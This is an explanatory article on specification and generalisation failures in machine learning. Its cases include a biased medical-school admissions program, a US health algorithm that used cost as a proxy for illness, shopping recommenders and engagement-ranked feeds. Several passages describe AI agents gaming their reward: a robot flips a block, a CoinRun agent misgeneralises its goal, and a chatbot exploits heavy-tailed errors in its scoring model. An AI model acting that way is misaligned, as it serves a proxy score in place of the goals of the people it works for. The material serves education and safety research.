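# Why AI systems trained on past data produce foolish results: failures of specification and generalisation

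## What a model trained on past data is asked to do

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a shopper's browsing history, into an output, such as a list of products. Its settings come from recorded examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Shops use such models to recommend goods, and banks use them to spot card fraud. People made predictions from records long before computers existed. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley used the birth and death records of Breslau to make a table for pricing life annuities. In their machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) draw from his table the general principle behind prediction, that unknown outcomes often follow patterns in past observations.

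A model can reproduce the patterns in its training records very well and still give an obviously foolish result. Sometimes this happens because the records contain something other than what people wanted, and sometimes because the pattern does not hold for the case at hand.

In a familiar example from online shopping, a shopper looks at many televisions, buys one, and is then recommended more televisions. *Behavioral filter for personalized recommendations* (Bradley, Turner and colleagues, 2013), an Amazon patent, explains that removing the television she bought from the list does not help, because the recommendations are based on a record that still includes her views and searches for all the other models.

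A member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to choose applicants for interview, and adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. The program gave women and people from racial minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. In *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) judged that the program added no new bias and was "merely reflecting" the bias that already existed.

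Both results are "dumb" in a narrow sense: the system does well on the quantity its makers chose, but its output doesn't reflect something that a person who knew the situation would notice at once. The shop's software found goods related to what the shopper had looked at, but she already had her television. The admissions program matched the decisions of a panel that was marking people down for their sex and their origins.

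### Examples, labels and loss

Training starts from a collection of *training examples*. In admissions, each example is one old application. Its *input* is the information the program receives about the applicant, such as exam grades, a surname and a place of birth. Its *label* is the recorded answer for that applicant, here the panel's grading. The *target* is the quantity the labels record, which has one value for each applicant. Here it is the panel's grading in general. The people who run the school and those who apply to it also have a *goal*, perhaps that the places go to those who will make the best doctors, but the records have no column for this.

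The *loss* is a number for how far the model's output lies from the label. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the function that training minimises as an expression that takes large values when the model performs poorly and small values when it performs well. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) little by little, so that the average loss over the past examples falls. In symbols, it looks for

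$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of past examples, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the input of example *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is its label. The model with parameters *θ* is *f<sub>θ</sub>*, so *f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)* is its output for that example, and *ℓ* is the loss for that output against that label. Multiplying the sum of the losses by 1/*n* gives their average. "Arg min" means the value of *θ* that makes this average smallest, which is written *θ̂*.

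In an invented example, a panel considers four applicants, invites the first two and rejects the others. The fourth has the same grades as the second but a foreign surname. The loss is 0 where the model agrees with the panel and 1 where it does not. A model that invites the first, second and fourth applicants treats equal grades equally, but its average loss is 1/4. A model that copies the panel exactly has an average loss of 0, so training selects it. Nothing in the formula could change that result, because the only information about right and wrong answers is in the labels, which are the panel's decisions.

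Statisticians call this method empirical risk minimisation. People want to minimise the loss on future cases, but *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that nobody can compute that loss, because nobody knows the distribution the cases come from. They therefore minimise the average loss over past records instead. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also treats the training of modern neural networks on labelled examples as empirical risk minimisation, over a set of networks. At St George's, a person did the fitting by hand, but the aim was the same.

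Some systems learn by acting instead of by copying answers. In *reinforcement learning*, a program (usually called an agent) tries out actions, and its designers write a rule that gives it a numerical *reward* for certain results. Training raises the reward instead of lowering a loss, and this target can also differ from the designers' goal.

### What a test on the same records can show

A model might do well on its training examples simply by storing them. Engineers therefore hold back part of the records, train on the rest, and measure the average loss on the held-back part, the *test set*. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what such a score can support. It is an estimate of the expected loss,

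$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

which is the loss that the model *f* would have on average over an endless supply of new inputs *X* and labels *Y* from the same source as the test set.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions under which the estimate is sound. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them. There must be enough test cases, all drawn independently from the same distribution, meaning one fixed mix of inputs and labels. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that weaker conditions sometimes suffice. For instance, reusing a test set does not always invalidate the inference, though the margin of error may become much wider.

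In another invented example, a school has 1,000 old applications with the panel's decisions. It trains a model on 800 chosen at random and tests it on the other 200. The model agrees with the panel on 190 of those, or 95%. With 200 test cases, chance could shift that figure by about 3 percentage points either way. With 20,000, the margin would shrink to about 0.3 points.

More test records would only narrow that margin. The held-back labels came from the same panel. If the panel marked down foreign surnames among the 800, it presumably did so among the 200 as well, and a model that has learned to do the same gets a *higher* score. The 95% shows that the patterns recur in similar records, but the test doesn't measure whether anyone should copy them.

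The test also cannot show that the patterns will last. A random split puts the same years and the same kinds of applicant in both parts, which ensures that all cases within the archive come from one distribution. That may no longer be true once the school starts using the model. Researchers call a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on a *distribution shift*. For example, the best current methods correctly read about 99.87% of the digits in MNIST, a well-known collection of small images of handwritten numerals, but that figure alone doesn't show how well they would read numerals on rain-soaked parcels. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue more generally that any claim wider than "new cases from the same source" needs further assumptions, and that each assumption needs its own evidence.

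### Telling the two failures apart

A model with an excellent test score can still go wrong in two ways. A *specification failure* is an unwanted result that would occur even if the model predicted or achieved its target perfectly. A *generalisation failure* is an unwanted result that occurs because what the model learned does not hold for the cases it is used on.

These definitions let us classify a failure by asking whether the result would still be unwanted if the model predicted its target perfectly on every case it will ever meet. If so, somebody chose the wrong target. If not, the target was good enough and the problem is what the model learned.

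The supposition goes back to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes objectives that cause harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". It distinguishes these from correct objectives that a system pursues badly because its data are too few or poorly chosen, or because the model is too simple. In an intermediate case, the designers can judge results properly but only occasionally, and the system extrapolates badly from those few judgements. Under the test, this would be a generalisation failure, since the judgements themselves were sound.

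The failure at St George's was one of specification, because a program that predicted the panel's gradings perfectly would also have reproduced the panel's treatment of women and minorities. Raising the program's correlation with the panel's gradings from 90–95% to 100% would have helped nobody whom the panel had marked down.

Whether the television recommendations are a failure of specification or generalisation depends on the model's target, which a shopper cannot see. If the shop trains its model to predict clicks, even a perfect predictor would keep showing televisions to people who still click on them after buying one, perhaps to check that they paid a fair price. If those people find the list useless, the shop has a specification failure. If the target is instead the next purchase, a perfect predictor would stop showing televisions, because hardly anyone buys a second set the same week.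 A model that still shows them has learned that people who look at televisions go on to buy one, which is true of most shoppers who are still looking, and has wrongly applied it to someone who has already bought. That is a generalisation failure, and changing the target would not address it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one AI system can fail in both ways at once. Suppose that applicants in the admissions case later began to arrive with a new school-leaving certificate that was not in the old records. The program would score them almost at random. Each failure needs a separate fix. Training on new gradings from the same panel that covered the certificate would fix the random scores, but even a model that predicted those gradings perfectly would reproduce the panel's bias. A better target, such as later performance as a doctor, would at least partly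 address the bias, but the program would still have no basis for interpreting the certificate.

Rudner and Toner picture the division another way, with three levels of specification. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, the *design specification* is the proxy the designer writes down, and the *revealed specification* is what the system does in the world. Very roughly, specification failures are mismatches between the ideal and design specifications, and generalisation failures are mismatches between the design and revealed specifications.

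One weakness of the test is that it requires a label for every case, including cases that nobody has labelled. It therefore works best when the target is a plain recorded event such as a click, because a shopper either clicks or does not. With a panel's judgement, there may be no good answer to how the 1979 panel would have judged a certificate that did not exist in 1979. If there is none, "perfect prediction" has no definite meaning for applicants with that certificate, and whether to blame the target or the learning becomes partly a matter of choice.

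### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

AI safety researchers have their own names for two special forms of these failures, and both names come mostly from work on agents that learn from reward.

*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot flipped the block over and collected the reward. They blame the misspecified task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm. This agrees with the test, because achieving that reward perfectly would still leave the blocks unstacked. Gaming is therefore one kind of specification failure, but not the only kind, since the program at St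 George's exploited no loophole and matched the gradings it was fitted to. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that a strong algorithm may find an odd solution that a weaker one would miss, so better learning can make a flawed target more harmful.

*Goal misgeneralisation* is a failure of generalisation rather than specification. A system competently pursues, in new conditions, an aim that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot always took the right route, and the agent earned reward by following it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong route. The agent followed that one too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while its penalties mounted. The reward was not at fault, because maximising it required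 visiting the spheres in the right order. In the best-known example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in the video game CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level.

Shah and colleagues classify goal misgeneralisation as a strict subset of generalisation failures. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. They call that a failure of capability. This agent was broken, whereas the one that followed the wrong bot was dumb in the sense given above. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation concerns only behaviour. The system must be capable of the intended task and act in a way that fits some other aim, but it need not contain a goal or desire anything.

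The distinction affects which repairs help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a learned model of how the world responds and a learned measure of reward. A more accurate model of the world should reduce plain incompetence, but if the measure of reward is biased, it can also make results worse, because the system pursues the wrong goal more competently.

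Shah and colleagues also found the pattern in Gopher, a large language model of that period, with no reward involved. They gave it ten sample dialogues about working out sums such as *x* + *y* − 3. In each sample two values were unknown, and the computer asked for both before it answered. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user typed 6 it correctly answered 8. The instructions had told it to state the value once every variable was known. But all ten samples contained a question, so "ask at least once, then answer" fitted them just as well as the rule the researchers intended.

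## When the measured target is not the goal

Designers usually train a model on a proxy because nobody has recorded the goal itself. Shops want satisfied customers but have records of clicks, universities want good students but have files of past admissions decisions, and chatbot companies want helpful answers but collect users' ratings. These records cost little to use and can supply the many examples that training needs.

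Health is especially hard to record because no single measurement covers all its aspects. Medical spending is one number per patient per year, and insurers already have it in their claims files. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues suggest that turning a vague aim into a label may be the most important decision in building a predictive model.

The gap between proxy and goal enters the model through the labels. Let *G* be the quantity people care about, *Y* the label and *D* = *Y* − *G* the gap between them. If training minimises the squared difference between output and label, the best possible output for a person with inputs *x* is the average label among people with those inputs, which splits into two parts:

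$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[G \mid x] + \mathbb{E}[D \mid x]$$

A model trained on a measured target learns the goal if the gap between the two is noise that averages zero, but it also learns any part of the gap that the inputs predict. Suppose two districts are equally ill, but one spends $1,000 less per person on care because its clinic is far away. A model that predicts cost from postcodes will score that district $1,000 lower. More data will make this estimate more precise but will not remove the difference.

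### A health programme that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. Such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the inputs and scores of one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later outcomes.

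The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

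The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

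The difference arose because Black patients received less care than white patients with the same needs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on transport, work and childcare, on trust in the health system, and on how doctors perceive Black patients, but they don't estimate how much each contributes. This was a specification failure, because even a perfect prediction of cost would have given equally ill patients unequal scores.

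To see how this affected places in the programme, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three models of their own in the same way, again without race, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

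| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible, and each model predicted the other two models' targets reasonably well. A designer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which label to use, yet the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

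The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and confirmed the problem. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the inputs and training process but replacing the label with an index that combined health and cost. With that change, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the study came out, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a version for general use.

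The case has since become a standard example. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts that in 2020 the US Congress asked a federal agency to review health algorithms that use race and ethnicity. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. Researchers have since tried to detect bad labels earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a test of a tool, AEquity, on the same three labels. Its developers report that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the label that minimised the bias.

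The new label is still a proxy. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that recorded diagnoses depend partly on clinicians' judgement and the resources available. A patient who seldom sees a doctor receives few diagnoses, even if she is very ill. Counts of chronic conditions therefore probably understate illness among people with poor access to care, and the true difference at the 97th percentile may have been larger than the measured one (4.8 against 3.8).

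### Why stronger selection widens the gap

The hospital's error followed a pattern, but even random error causes trouble when people use a score to pick the highest cases. Suppose each case has a true value *V*, which follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is an independent normal error with the same mean and variance.

One case scores 3. Since *V* and *X* have the same distribution, neither is likelier than the other to account for the high total, so on average each contributes half. The expected true value is 1.5. For other variances, the rule is

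$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, u$$

where σ² stands for the variance of each part. If the error had variance 3, the fraction would be 1/4 and the same score would mean an expected true value of only 0.75.

With equal variances, a score of 1 overstates the true value by 0.5 on average and a score of 3 overstates it by 1.5. Stricter selection picks higher scores, so the gap grows:

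| Cases selected | Average score | Average true value | Average true value if one could select on it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

Average true value still rises at every step. The blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that if this kind of noise is the only problem, the case with the highest score is still the best pick. It would be a mistake to treat that score as the true value, but someone who knows the two variances can correct for the noise by halving the score.

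### Errors with heavy tails

That reassurance depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that the true values are as before and the scores match them exactly, except in one record in 1,000, where a clerk's slip adds 100 points. Among cases scoring at least 2, the average true value is about 2.3. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to 1.9, because slips now account for a large share of the cases that pass. At a threshold of 4 the average is 0.13, and at 5 it is practically zero. Nearly every case that passes thresholds this high does so because of a slip, and slips are as likely to occur in poor cases as in good ones.

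Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential, such as e<sup>−*x*</sup>, as *x* grows. In the clerk example, a threshold above 100 would begin to favour high true values again. With a heavy tail there are always larger errors further out. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is independent of the true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier, then

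$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

(The proof requires a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail.) As the threshold *t* rises, the selected cases become on average no better than cases picked at random. If the errors are instead independent and normal, and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected cases grows without bound.

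When companies train a chatbot on a score learned from users' ratings, they commonly penalise it for straying from the original model, to limit the damage from errors in the score. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can also fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. The chatbot can earn an arbitrarily high average score by behaving almost exactly as before and, on rare occasions, producing a hugely overrated answer, while being no more useful.

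Kwa and colleagues also examined two openly available scoring models of the time. The scores looked light-tailed in most of their tests, and one test was ambiguous. This is mildly encouraging, but a light tail guarantees good results only if the error is also independent of the true value, which they think is untrue in practice. They describe a proxy whose error is zero when the true value is below −1 or above 1, and normally distributed with variance 4 when it is in between. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. Yet nearly all the cases that score above a high enough threshold have true values between −1 and 1 and large positive errors, so the average true value of the selected cases cannot exceed about 1.

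Dependence might also explain why, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reported, optimising too hard against small scoring models made the results worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the answers with the largest errors had features that people disliked. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal treatment that does not assume independence.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, where pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong law, where it damages the goal. They proved that, in their setting, the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which law applies.

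### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) cites his 1975 remark that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the several mechanisms the law covers.

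*Regressional Goodhart* is the effect in the calculation above, where selecting for a high score also selects for error. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably lose to the best player, who is 6 feet 3 inches tall according to *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the relationship between proxy and goal. That definition fits this variant awkwardly, because a taller player is still more likely to be good than a shorter one. Manheim and Garrabrant also consider metrics that have several causes, of which the goal is only one. Medical cost is such a metric, since it depends on access to care as well as illness. They regard these cases as a worse form of regressional Goodhart when the extra causes behave like noise. Access to care did not behave like noise at the hospital, because it differed by race.

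In *extremal Goodhart*, selection reaches values so unusual that the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. Sometimes the designers have fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line to a curve, and the error becomes serious only far from the data. In other cases the relationship itself changes. A wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built for, so its top readings no longer match the damage outside. If the target is a learned estimate of the goal, this is a generalisation failure, since the estimate was sound for ordinary cases. One remedy is to choose an option with a high but not extreme score.

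Someone who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball. This is *causal Goodhart*, in which a person changes the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Selecting people who already play basketball would produce a tall group, but making people play wouldn't make them taller. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a similar example for chatbots. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model might learn to reward length. Picking answers by that score would then give users longer answers that are no better. The obvious precaution is to check that the proxy causes the goal before trying to raise the proxy.

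*Adversarial Goodhart* occurs only when other people with their own aims respond to the measure. In a well-known story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it. A simpler example is an aspiring basketball player who lies about his height. Keeping the measure secret can help for a while, but according to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, nobody understands this variant well enough to prevent it reliably.

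### When a flawed proxy still beats judgement

A flawed score could still do better than a doctor's unaided impression. Suppose the error in the doctor's estimate has variance 3, while the score's error still has variance 1. Choosing the top 10% by the doctor's estimate gives an average true value of 0.88, compared with 1.24 for the score. If the two errors are independent, combining the estimates with more weight on the score is better than using either alone, and gives 1.33.

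The health study gives the reply some support. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the patients who joined the programme, about 1.3% of the sample, had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. Enrolling the same number of people strictly by predicted cost would have covered 4.7%, so even the flawed target would have captured more illness than the real decisions did. It would also have slightly lowered the share of Black patients among those enrolled, from 19.2% to 17.2%.

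If the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores, 18.3% would have been Black, compared with 19.2% of those actually enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but chance could easily produce that difference. The result casts doubt on the hope that doctors who review an algorithm's output will correct for a bad target. It is not a clean comparison between the score and unaided doctors, however, because the algorithm had already prompted the doctors and enrolment also depended on administrative rules.

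The manager's reply therefore holds only under fairly specific conditions. The proxy's error must be smaller than the judge's, and it must not fall mainly on one group, because the average would hide which group bears it. Selection must also stay within the range where somebody has compared the proxy with the goal. The people being scored must not be able to raise their scores without serving the goal.

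Even then, a model with a different target may be a better comparison than unaided judgement. When the researchers simulated filling the same number of places by predicted chronic conditions instead of predicted cost, the selected patients had 7.6% of all active chronic conditions, and 29.2% of the patients were Black. The hospital already had the records needed to train a model that predicts chronic conditions.

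## Recommendations that ignore what the user wants

Online shops and social media platforms use records of views, purchases and replies as proxies for what people want now. The mistakes this causes are easiest to follow in online shops, because a reader can work through a shop's method by hand.

### From records to a ranked list

*Buy It Again* (Bhagat, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2018), a paper by Amazon staff, describes most recommendations of the time as variations on showing customers products similar to those they have bought, viewed or rated. The shop usually judges similarity by counting how many people viewed or bought both products, with little regard to what the products are. This method is called *item-to-item recommendation*, and the numbers it uses are *co-occurrence counts*.

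Bradley and colleagues explain in the Amazon patent that products people buy together, such as dishes and utensils, are often complements, while products people view together are often substitutes. Someone who views several microwaves in a row, for example, is probably comparing them.

In an invented example, a shopper views televisions A and B and then buys A. For each of these three actions, the shop finds earlier customers who did the same thing. It calculates, for example, what share of those who viewed A also viewed television C, and what share of those who bought A also bought C. It then adds up the shares for each product and ranks the products by their totals.

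| Product | Score from viewing A | Score from viewing B | Score from buying A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Television B | 0.60 | – | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Television A | – | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |
| Wall bracket | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Cable | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Suppose a shopper now owns television A. Removing it from her recommendations still leaves televisions C and B ranked above a wall bracket, because their high scores come from her page views.

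### Discarding the search that led to a purchase

Bradley and colleagues propose filtering the record of the shopper's actions instead of the list of recommendations. Before calculating any recommendations, their program discards every action after which she bought something in the same category.

In the example, both viewing columns disappear and only the scores from buying A remain. The wall bracket now scores 0.25, the cable 0.15, and the other televisions 0.01 each. The purchase has to stay in the record because it connects her to the bracket. The patent makes the same point about a new camera and a camera case.

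This works only if the categories match the way people shop. Suppose a shopper looked at a printer before she bought a laptop. If the shop files both under "electronics", the filter discards her interest in the printer, which she may still want. Bradley and colleagues suggest starting with the broadest category and narrowing it when buyers there generally want several items. They would exempt books, music and films, because someone who has bought one album may well want another. A person could also tell the system to treat two categories as one, such as high-end and compact cameras, because somebody who has just chosen a high-end camera has probably finished shopping for compact ones too.

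The filter changes the model's inputs but not its target, which suits a generalisation failure. It still has gaps. If the shopper bought her television elsewhere, the shop has no purchase to compare with the televisions she viewed. The patent covers this by letting customers report such purchases, or by obtaining records from other sites. The basic procedure also discards only actions that came before the purchase, so if she looks at televisions again the next day to check that she paid a fair price, they can return to her list. Amazon claimed the method in 2013, but the patent does not show that its shop uses it.

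### Products that people do buy again

Hiding everything a customer has already bought would be a mistake with toothpaste. When Bhagat and colleagues looked at popular shopping sites in January 2014, they found none with a feature that suggested products from a customer's own purchase history. They set out to build one, and began with a *repeat customer probability* for each product:

$$\text{RCP} = \frac{\text{customers who bought the product more than once}}{\text{customers who bought it at least once}}$$

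The system recommends a past purchase only if this fraction exceeds a threshold. A particular model of television would presumably fall below the threshold, while nappies would exceed it.

The fraction does not account for time. Bhagat and colleagues imagine a customer who has bought paper towels four times in the past year, most recently a week ago, and laundry detergent three times, most recently three months ago. If the repeat probabilities are 0.22 for the towels and 0.21 for the detergent, the towels always rank first, even though she has a fresh supply.

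Using her own buying habits doesn't automatically help. A standard statistical model estimates her purchase rate as

$$\lambda = \frac{k + \alpha}{t + \beta}$$

where *k* is the number of times she has bought the product, *t* is the time since her first purchase, and *α* and *β* come from other customers' behaviour. The estimates are about 0.36 purchases a month for towels and 0.27 for detergent, so the towels still win. Worse, every purchase adds one to *k*, so the estimated rate jumps just after she has bought the product, when she needs it least.

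Bhagat and colleagues therefore changed the denominator:

$$\lambda = \frac{k + \alpha}{t_{\text{purch}} + 2\,|t_{\text{mean}} - t| + \beta}$$

Here *t* is the time since her last purchase, *t*<sub>mean</sub> is her average gap between purchases, and *t*<sub>purch</sub> is the time between her first and last purchases. The score rises until her usual gap has passed and then falls. After twice the usual gap, the model uses the earlier formula again. Towels now score 0.25 and detergent 0.29, so detergent comes first.

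The researchers held back the latest week of purchases and measured *precision*, the share of recommended products that customers went on to buy. They also asked internal test customers for their opinions. They then ran 14-day trials of two of the four models on Amazon's website, comparing randomly chosen groups of visitors.

| Basis of the model | Precision of the top three, compared with RCP | What happened next |
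|---|---|---|
| RCP alone | – | Customers complained that it recommended products too early |
| Typical gap between purchases among all customers | +8.2% | Clicks per product shown rose 7.1% against the existing page |
| Customer's own purchase rate | +32.3% | Customers complained that it recommended products too early |
| Own rate, adjusted for time since last purchase | +36.5% | Clicks rose a further 1.3% against the typical-gap model |

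The model that used the customer's own rate gained about four times as much precision as the typical-gap model, but only the typical-gap model was deployed on the website. Purchase records don't show whether customers were irritated to see paper towels a week after buying them, so a test on those records couldn't measure that irritation. The 7.1% is solid evidence that people clicked more, since the new feature often displaced other recommendations on the page. Clicks are only a proxy for what customers want, but Bhagat and colleagues report that measures such as products purchased moved in the same direction.

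### Accurate estimates and useless lists

A shop can also estimate every probability correctly and still produce a list that most customers find silly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of people who have just bought a television buy another within a month, perhaps for a bedroom, while only 0.5% buy an unrelated item such as a kettle. If the target is sales and there is one place to fill, the television is the right choice, even though recommending it is useless to 98% of these customers.

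A model that could correctly predict each person's purchases would show televisions only to the 200 people who will buy one. The shop's records may contain nothing that distinguishes those people from the rest. If so, 2% is the best estimate for everybody, and a model that gives this estimate has not learned anything false.

The ranking does depend on treating a wasted recommendation as free. Suppose that showing a television to someone who has no use for it costs the shop a fraction *c* of the value of a sale, perhaps because she stops looking at recommendations, and that she simply ignores an unwanted kettle. If a sale of either product is worth the same, the television is better only if

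$$0.02 - 0.98\,c > 0.005$$

which means *c* must be below about 1.5%. Even a small amount of annoyance would reverse the ranking, but nobody records it. Bradley and colleagues recognise a similar cost in advertising on other companies' websites, where a shop may pay for each item it displays. There they suggest a stricter filter, which discards all browsing before the latest purchase, whatever the category.

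Scoring products one by one causes another problem when the list is longer. Suppose a list has ten places, and there are ten televisions that would each sell to 2% of these customers, or 200 people, if shown alone. The program fills all ten places with televisions. But the same 200 people would buy any of them, and each wants only one, so the list still makes 200 sales. One television and nine unrelated products that sell to 0.5% each would make about 650. The list of ten televisions is therefore poor even by the shop's own target, and the shop could fix it by scoring whole lists.

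### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

A social media feed is also a ranked list, but its target is usually engagement. A purchase is fairly good evidence that someone wanted the product, because they paid for it, but a reply takes almost no effort and may express disgust. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, reposts and staying on a post for at least two minutes.

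In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of the ranking from people's own choices to follow angry accounts.

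Participants then saw both sets of tweets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the average difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers vary).

| Answer | All tweets | Political tweets only |
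|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's selection of tweets overall, but they preferred the chronological feed for political tweets, by a margin three times as large. The algorithm's small overall advantage therefore probably came from tweets about other subjects.

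The political tweets in the engagement feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Readers reported that the engagement feed made them happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, because platforms choose algorithms that keep users coming back.

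The political result looks like a specification failure, because a model that predicted every reply and every pause perfectly would still choose tweets that provoke them. The sample limits how widely the numbers apply, since participants were younger and more often Democrats than the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The study also captured the feed at only one point in time, so it can't show whether the changes in feeling last.

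### Personal values and replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people what they care about in life, whereas Milli and colleagues asked about individual posts. Epstein's team recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, matching the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their values on a standard psychological scale, which covers 19 values such as caring, tradition and achievement. The researchers used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, and measured which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects.

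The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by the posts. The correlation is 1 if they match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For all posts from the accounts people followed, it averaged 0.30, so people mostly followed accounts that shared their values. For the values the algorithm amplified, it averaged −0.15. The algorithm favoured posts about tradition, following rules and public security, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

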